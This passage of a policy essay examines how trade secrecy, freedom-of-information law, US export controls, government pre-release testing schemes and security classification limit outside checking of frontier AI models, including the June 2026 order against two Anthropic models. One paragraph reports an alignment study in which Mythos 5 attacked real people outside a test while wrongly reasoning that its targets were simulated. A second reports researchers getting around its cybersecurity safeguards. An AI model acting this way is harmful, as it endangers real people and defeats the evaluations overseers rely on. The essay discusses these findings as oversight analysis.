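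The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create significant security problems or endanger confidential information, "in particular trade secrets." It must propose another way to give the researcher data that would serve the same purpose. For example, it might offer a secure computer on which the researcher can analyze the data without taking it away. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

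Article 40 requires researchers to commit to publishing their results free of charge. This makes it a better model for public verification than the AI Act's evaluations, even though the underlying data may stay secret, because other specialists can read the method, object to it, and apply for the same data. However, the research must concern certain risks to society in the EU, and the law covers platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such. A researcher could use it to study a model built into a social network, but probably not to ask Anthropic for the records of its biological tests.

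### How secrecy returns after access

Journalists and scientists may try to get a company's evidence from a government that has obtained it. In the United States they can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received from food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm, and the Court rejected that test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

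An AI developer could easily meet this standard if federal evaluators promised secrecy before they arrived. It would have to show only that a bad test result was commercial information it normally kept to itself, not that a rival could profit from it. A 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold information, but courts have disagreed about how demanding this requirement is. Officials also have a personal reason for caution, because a federal employee who reveals a trade secret without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

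The Illinois General Assembly's law explicitly prevents the public from using the state's freedom-of-information law to get incident reports, assessments of risk from models used inside a company, or any unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes that the state receives. EU law as written is somewhat more open, because an overriding public interest can outweigh a company's commercial interests when someone requests a document.

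Trade agreements can prevent a government from getting the evidence. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 forbids each country to require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software from another member country. A Canadian law requiring every American developer to submit its code before release could therefore violate the agreement. But the agreement lets regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, as long as they protect it from unauthorized disclosure.

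It is also doubtful that these clauses cover model weights, because programmers do not write weights as instructions. A developer might argue that weights express an algorithm, and the clauses leave room for that dispute because their negotiators had ordinary software in mind. Either way, a source-code clause would do little to stop a regulator from obtaining test records, transcripts and board minutes.

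### Can a regulator's private knowledge replace public checking?

The case for confidential access depends on the assumption that the public doesn't need to see the evidence if someone trustworthy has seen it. Drug regulators have worked largely on this assumption for decades. The assumption is reasonable for some evidence, because publishing a model's weights to prove it is safe would be absurd, and very few citizens could make sense of 1,300 agent transcripts.

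The public needs to know that the check took place. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's safety claim is false, and that an evaluation would expose a false claim 70% of the time and never reject a true one. If people know that the regulator evaluated the model and found nothing wrong, they should put the chance that the claim is false at about 7%. If they know only that the regulator has taken no action, and think there was a 30% chance that it evaluated the model at all, the figure is still about 16%. With these invented numbers, the regulator could more than halve the public's remaining doubt by announcing that it had done the evaluation and found nothing wrong, without revealing any secrets.

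A regulator can also be wrong. Anthropic's critics found weaknesses in its biological tests, such as the limited resources it gave the model, by reading a public document. If an evaluation stays inside the Commission, the only outsider who can criticize it this way is the developer, which will complain only if the result is too harsh. The European Commission can consult its scientific panel, and it called a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, 2026. But each panel member has signed a declaration of confidentiality, so a member who thought the Commission had misread a developer's confidential files couldn't publish them to prove it.

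Confidential access is therefore a good substitute for public checking in disputes about recorded facts, such as whether a company ran its safety filters or reported the right score, but not in disputes about judgment, such as whether a test was hard enough or a threshold was set at the right level. Outsiders can usefully debate those judgments if they know which version of the model the regulator tested, what access it had, how it reached its conclusion and whether any of its experts disagreed. The Commission could publish most of that information without breaking Article 78.

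## Export controls on models and on the people who may test them

A developer can share its trade secrets with an evaluator it trusts, but it can't exempt that evaluator from export control law. In June 2026, the US government used that law to bar every foreign national from two Anthropic models, and for two weeks no customer could use either one.

### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover most American goods, software and know-how, especially those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

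The statutory definition of "technology" in these export rules covers information necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This includes both a blueprint and a spoken explanation of how to build from it.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), sending any item out of the United States is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

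A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code in speech or writing, according to the copy of the regulation in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* (2016). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts BIS's 2016 explanation that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to technology is necessarily a release.

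A company usually doesn't need a license to export something that isn't on BIS's list of controlled items, unless the rules restrict the destination, the recipient or the purpose.

### Two exclusions, and how an evaluator can lose one

The regulations do not cover published information. If a developer posts a model's weights online for anyone to download, a foreign evaluator can study them without a license.

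The other exclusion covers the results of fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. In a separate answer, BIS confirms that a collaboration limited to such research doesn't need a license, even if the foreign partner is on the Entity List, the bureau's list of restricted organizations.

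The exclusion is of limited help to evaluators because it covers the results of research, but not controlled technology that a developer provides for that research. Confidential weights therefore don't become exempt when a developer shares them with a scientist.

The exclusion also requires that researchers be free to publish. A sponsor may review the draft only to make sure it doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. OpenAI's agreements with METR went further by requiring OpenAI's approval of METR's text on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. While an evaluator is bound by a restriction like that, the exclusion doesn't cover any technology in its findings, and the evaluator might need a license to discuss them with a foreign colleague. A confidentiality agreement meant to protect a developer's trade secrets can therefore bring an evaluator's own work under export control.

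Many findings, such as a score on a biology test, contain no technology in the legal sense because they don't explain how to build a model. But a detailed account of how the developer trained the model's safeguards might count as technology.

### One team with three kinds of access

Suppose one of three evaluators in a California office is a Canadian on a work visa. The developer could give the team an interface to the model, the model's weights, or documents about its training.

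| What the team gets | Has the developer exported something to the Canadian? | Would it need a license in early December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An interface for sending prompts and reading replies | No, on BIS's traditional reading; yes, on the reading behind its June 2026 letter | No, because Commerce has withdrawn the letter |
| A copy of the weights | Probably | Usually not, because the control list has no entry for model weights |
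| Unpublished documents on training methods | Yes, if they reveal technology | Usually not, unless an entry on the list covers the methods |

A Canadian who tests the model only through an interface never sees the weights, architecture or source code, but the model's replies can still raise export control problems. If the model explained how to make a controlled missile part, that explanation could itself be controlled technology, which the developer would have released to a Canadian.

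The weights are harder to classify. Harvard Law Review calls access to them "probably a technology release." A developer could object that weights resemble object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, because nobody can read billions of numbers. The deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. This argument would fail if a Canadian tester worked from Toronto, because sending any item abroad is an export.

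Training methods fit the definition of technology best. Even an informal conversation about how the developer filtered its data could be a release of technology, although methods the developer has already published are exempt.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most capable closed models to the export control list under a new entry, 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and excluded models with published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

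### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Like the later 5.2 versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and only Fable 5 was open to the public. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a license. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that, according to a customer's later court complaint, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and faced civil and criminal penalties if it failed.

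Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. It called the safeguard problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

An American evaluator in California also lost access, though the restrictions were not aimed at Americans. Restoring access only for Americans would have been difficult even with more time. Greenberg Traurig points out that a deemed export can happen indirectly, for example when a company's software automatically passes a foreign employee's request to the model. Evaluators constantly work this way. The Canadian in the example could write a script that sends Fable 5 a thousand prompts overnight without ever logging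 in to the model.

In a new letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not address the requirement for Fable 5.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

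### The two legal grounds

Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. A regulation, § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

The statute lists a letter informing someone of a license requirement as an example of an interim control, which supports the government's position. But it ties these controls to technologies identified through an interagency process that is supposed to include a public comment period. A confidential letter that arrived without warning is hard to reconcile with that process.

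The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons. Commerce could answer that a ban on a few nationalities would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence service would open an account through someone in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

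The most damaging objection is that the users seem to have received nothing that counts as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. A person who types a question to Fable 5 and reads the answer looks very much like a user of any other cloud software.

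The government's best reply is that access to a model starts to resemble a transfer if a rival can use the model's answers to rebuild its abilities. In a technique called distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of extracting abilities from its models this way.

Harvard Law Review doubts the distillation argument because programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good but not decisive, since distillation may be the more practical threat. Even so, the argument doesn't justify a ban on ordinary testing such as SecureBio's BioTIER, because nobody could copy a frontier model from its answers to 542 prompts.

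Commerce also never identified the controlled items that the models supposedly help develop, produce or use. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's reply might itself be controlled technology when it contains the necessary information. This theory would avoid the dispute over access, because the user plainly receives the reply. But the letter was about the models themselves, and it covered harmless replies as well as dangerous ones.

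Anthropic might also have cited the exclusion for published information, since anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. The essay calls this argument plausible. It seems weaker than the objection about access, because subscribers could use the model but couldn't obtain a copy.

### Legion's lawsuit and the later rules

Anthropic complied with the order. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which its complaint called "integral to building and operating its platform," according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorized.

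Legion's lawsuit faces two obstacles. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show something more serious, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers. Legion also got the model back a week after it sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide, although Legion can point to Lutnick's warning that the controls might return. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

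Congress could settle whether BIS can regulate remote access to controlled items by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power and was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power today. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency arguably already has.

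In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access that covers hardware, specifically advanced chips and servers (BIS 2026). A company now needs a license to export such chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Because the requirement applies to the sale of the chips, which is clearly an export, BIS could leave open whether using a model from abroad is also an export. A foreign evaluator who queries an American model still has no published rule to consult.

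Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet classified, to publish the technical thresholds at which a model needs a license. Developers and evaluators would then know in advance which models need one.

### Requests in place of rules

After June, the government mostly got what it wanted through requests. Officials had already asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process wasn't "optimal."

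By August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners with early access to their most capable models, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House described participation as voluntary.

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested leading American models before release since 2023, also on a voluntary basis. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without giving it to the institute first, and gave no public reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organizations did get access.

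A likely reason emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies." The official said the policy had applied to every new frontier model and was meant to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

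None of this proves that the request kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would be consistent with the request if American testers had finished early enough to leave the British some time. The order of testing matters a great deal when the testing period is short. SecureBio, for example, had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a second tester who had to wait for the first might have had a few days.

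On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer, and began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. Mythos 5.1 was already out by then, and Bloomberg reported that ENISA still had no access to it. ENISA needs Anthropic's cooperation, but the European Commission can order access to a model, which could create a direct conflict of laws. If Commerce sent another letter like the one in June and the Commission then ordered an evaluation, Anthropic could not lawfully obey the Commission until it had an American license.

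Requests have some advantages, since the government can tailor one to a particular model and drop it within weeks, as it apparently did for Britain. But Legion could sue over the June letter because it gave legal grounds in writing, which anyone could read once Bloomberg had published it. An evaluator who loses access because of a phone call to the developer has no license to apply for and may never learn the reason. A developer is also unlikely to refuse a request when the Commerce Secretary has reserved the right to bring back the controls.

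*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realizes and occasionally slows them down. The article says the administration has rejected or pulled back several unnamed models, and it compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime."

### Chinese rules that could stop a foreign check

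A foreign evaluator who wanted to inspect a Chinese developer would face several laws. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled items that a Chinese company or citizen provides to a foreigner, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The government also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. In 2020, it added some AI techniques to the group requiring a license, including personalized recommendation and certain speech and text technologies. A developer might need permission to explain a training method in one of these categories.

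China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires a security review before a company sends "important data" abroad. It also forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval, which could prevent a Chinese developer from answering a formal demand by the European Commission. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, can cover scientific and technological matters, and the counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, extends to documents and data that bear on national security and interests. Neither law gives foreigners a clear way to find out beforehand whether it covers a training record, so collecting one could be dangerous for the evaluator and for any employee who helps.

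Foreigners can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, as METR has done with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They can download the files without permission from either government. But the files don't settle claims about training data or company practices.

### Security against scrutiny

The security case for export controls is strongest for model weights. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and no later order can get it back. Training methods raise a similar problem, because nobody can make a person forget them. Requiring a license to export either seems reasonable, especially if evaluators can do most of their deeper tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

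Access through an interface is less risky because the developer can record every prompt and close the account. Some danger remains, since testers often get versions with fewer safeguards than the public product, and a spy on a testing team could misuse one. That is a reason to vet testers, but nationality is a crude way to do it. The June order treated a British government employee like a Russian intelligence officer. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted chosen organizations along with their foreign staff, a more precise approach that it could also use for evaluators.

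The White House's stated reason for going first, to secure American systems, also has some merit. A model that finds unknown software flaws gives its first users a head start, which the government wants to use for repairs. This justifies a short delay for allies, but not excluding them until after the release. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so British testers would be looking for the same flaws.

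Controls like those in the June letter can also keep foreign testers from discovering dangerous behaviour. In July, soon after Commerce lifted the controls, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Under the June letter, the institute would have needed an American license to run any of these tests on Mythos 5.

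American testers might have found the same problem, but they may have less capacity to look. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that no serious AI strategy for Britain can rely on the British testing institute's access for more than another two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If he is right, the public will lose both a second opinion and a source of published findings, since the British institute published what it learned about Mythos 5 while the National Security Agency does its vetting in secret.

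## Security classification of tests and results

The US government may classify what its own testers learn, so the National Security Agency (NSA) can vet AI models in secret. A developer can waive its trade secrets, and the Commerce Department can grant an export license, but a developer that wants the public to see a classified test of its own model can only ask the government to release the results.

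### Who may classify information, and who may see it

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the general rules. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify. The president, the vice president and agency heads named by the president have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
2. The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone produce it.
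3. The information falls into one of eight categories. They include weapons systems, intelligence methods, weaknesses in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.
4. The official can identify or describe damage to national security that could reasonably follow from its release.

Information is classified as Top Secret if its release could cause "exceptionally grave" damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Confidential if it could cause lesser damage. Anyone who copies or summarizes classified material has to carry its markings into the new document. An official can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something the separate facts don't. A list of 200 test questions drawn from public papers might qualify, because the selection could show which steps in making a weapon the government considers hard.

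To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. Because of the last requirement, a submarine engineer with a clearance has no right to read a test of an AI model's biological capabilities. Only US citizens can normally get a clearance, so a Canadian evaluator would usually be excluded.

People with this access often also agree to show the government what they write on the subject before they publish it, a duty called prepublication review that can last for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted for review, although the government conceded for that case that the book revealed nothing classified.

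Under the 2009 order, officials also may not classify information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and they should leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. But only people who already have lawful access can formally challenge a classification, and the challenge procedure doesn't cover drafts in prepublication review. Anyone else can ask an agency to declassify a document, but they have to describe it well enough for the agency to find it, and the agency may refuse to confirm that it exists. Classification usually lasts ten years, so test results for a 2026 model would usually be declassified too late to help anyone decide whether to use it.

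### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets stricter rules for nuclear weapons information, under a category called Restricted Data. The category covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.725.3 Definitions* reproduces this definition, which excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

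| | Information under the 2009 order | Restricted Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes it secret | An official's decision | The Act itself, from the moment the data exist |
| Who has to have produced it | The government, or someone working for it, unless the government owns or controls it | Anyone |
| When the secrecy ends | On a set date or event, usually within 25 years | When the government declassifies it |

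Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret," an idea courts have hardly tested. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had written without access to classified files. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the Atomic Energy Act can constitutionally bar a private author from publishing.

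The Department of Energy's rules limit how the Act applies to private work. According to the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, only the secretary or deputy secretary can decide that information generated privately, without a government contract, is Restricted Data, and only in writing. The version of *§ 1045.90* on CustomsMobile also requires the department to announce the decision publicly, but not to reveal any details. A company that tests its model on nuclear questions therefore shouldn't assume that publishing every answer is already a crime, but the secretary could still decide that the answers are Restricted Data after the company has done the work.

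Suppose a company with no government contract asks its model 50 questions about bomb design. If the model gives a correct answer that the government has never declassified, the answer fits the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, even though a machine wrote it on a private server. The company probably can't tell, because it would have to know the secret to recognize a correct answer. If it asks a government weapons designer to grade the answers, the grades are also sensitive, since they show which of the model's statements a bomb builder could rely on. Even from a score of 45 out of 50, a would-be bomb builder would learn that the model was worth consulting. The company could therefore be unable to publish the questions, the answers or possibly the score.

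The 2009 order doesn't cover a company's own hacking test unless the government owns or controls the information or had the company produce it.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company announced the dates and models but not the findings.

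In 2025, Anthropic described a later stage of the work. NNSA had written a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that flags suspicious conversations. To test it, the company generated artificial harmful and benign conversations, and NNSA confirmed that the classifier's verdicts matched the intended labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, flagged none of the benign ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall.

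Outsiders can learn a fair amount from those three numbers without seeing the conversations. They imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300, so a little over 80 were benign. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 benign conversations could still wrongly flag up to about 4% of benign conversations in the long run. Anthropic did find false alarms once the classifier was running on real traffic, including conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool then recognized as harmless.

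But these figures describe only a safeguard, and the public doesn't know what the NNSA's experts got out of Claude during their year of testing, or whether it would have helped anyone make a weapon. Anthropic also didn't publish the list of warning signs, so a reader can't judge whether the artificial conversations resembled what a careful weapons builder would type.

### CAISI's agreements and the order of June 2

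The Commerce Department's main testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were renegotiated and remained in place, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

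This is good access, and the government's testers could learn things that the public never will. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wanted CAISI to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with." But later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

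On June 2, President Trump signed the order that the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out in full. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build two things. One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The other was a voluntary scheme that works as follows:

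1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model," meaning one whose hacking ability passes a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

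The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," and the order mentions no public report. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory license. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, it couldn't be used to check a claim like Anthropic's about biological weapons.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asked what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if the testers and the developer disagree about a fix. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway. That would be risky, since ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models. The Brennan Center also doubted that the agencies had enough experts, because CISA had lost a third of its staff.

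### The reported halt to publication

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results within the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying in general terms that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

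To classify a report, an official must identify damage to national security and may not act merely to avoid embarrassment. Neither rule applies when an official tells an agency to stop publishing unclassified reports, and nobody can appeal such an order to the panel that hears classification disputes.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26. Budd (2026) called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise critical but asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The second argument may have been more persuasive, judging by what CAISI published next.

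### The August framework

On August 3, the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. They did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies, according to sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners.

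The June order requires classification only for the benchmarking, not for the rest of the framework, such as who takes part, how long the government keeps a model and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Five Democratic senators asked for a public framework on August 3. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The request was modest, because the 2009 order already tells officials to put classified material in a separate addendum, where practicable, if it makes up a small part of a document. But the framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version appears to have followed by early December.

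The framework also reportedly excludes models with public weights, which outsiders can test themselves. The secret review therefore applies to the models that outsiders have the most trouble checking.

### What the government publishes now

CAISI has since become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page says its job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous abilities, which suggests that other agencies handle the classified ones.

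If there was a complete halt, it was short. On July 17, the center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. On July 23, it published a joint report with the UK's AI Security Institute on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and later an evaluation of GLM-5.3. The center has also issued testing guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. But NIST's list of the center's publications includes no evaluation of an American model since June.

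That gap predates the June instruction. The last pre-release report on an American model in the list is a joint test with the British institute from 2024, under the Biden administration. The model evaluations that the center published between then and June 2026 were also of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The public therefore already had no access to most of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had finished by May, whether or not anyone had classified them.

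NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the government can publish about a model's hacking ability when it chooses to. It rates the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that the model's safeguards allow help with developing attacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Publishing these findings warns defenders and gives attackers little, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and measure it. There is more reason to withhold results for an unreleased American model, which attackers cannot test themselves. Once that model is on sale, they can test it too, and the case for withholding a general rating becomes much weaker.

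### Second-hand accounts of classified work

When a classified result becomes public, nobody may be able to check it. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described a test of Anthropic's Mythos. Warner said the model took only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems." The Economist repeated the remark. Its defense editor later wrote that a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was an exercise in which authorized testers attacked the agency's internal networks to find weaknesses. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* recounts these statements.

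The two accounts are partly compatible, because a model could break into many systems quickly during an authorized exercise. The result is far less alarming if the testers gave the model a password and a map of the network than if it got in from the internet. The public doesn't know which happened, or even which model was tested. Warner named only "Mythos," and the testers had access through a program that began with Mythos Preview, the model before Mythos 5. Weaknesses in classified networks are a good reason for secrecy, but the government could have published the starting conditions in general terms once the senator's account was in the news.

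Secrecy can also keep evidence from a model's developer. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, while Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

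Officials may classify information about military operations, so any records of Maven's queries to Claude are probably secret. Anthropic can test the model on invented targeting problems, but those tests can't show whether Claude's advice in Minab was bad. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

### How much a secret pass is worth

If the government reveals only that a model passed a classified test, how much that should reassure people depends mostly on how many dangerous models the test would catch.

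Suppose an outsider starts out 80% sure that a model is safe, and the test passes 95% of safe models. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe and 760 of those would pass. If the test detects 90% of the 200 dangerous models, the other 20 also pass, so 760 of the 780 models that pass are safe, or about 97%. If it detects only 30%, 140 dangerous models pass, and the safe share is 760 out of 900, or about 84%.

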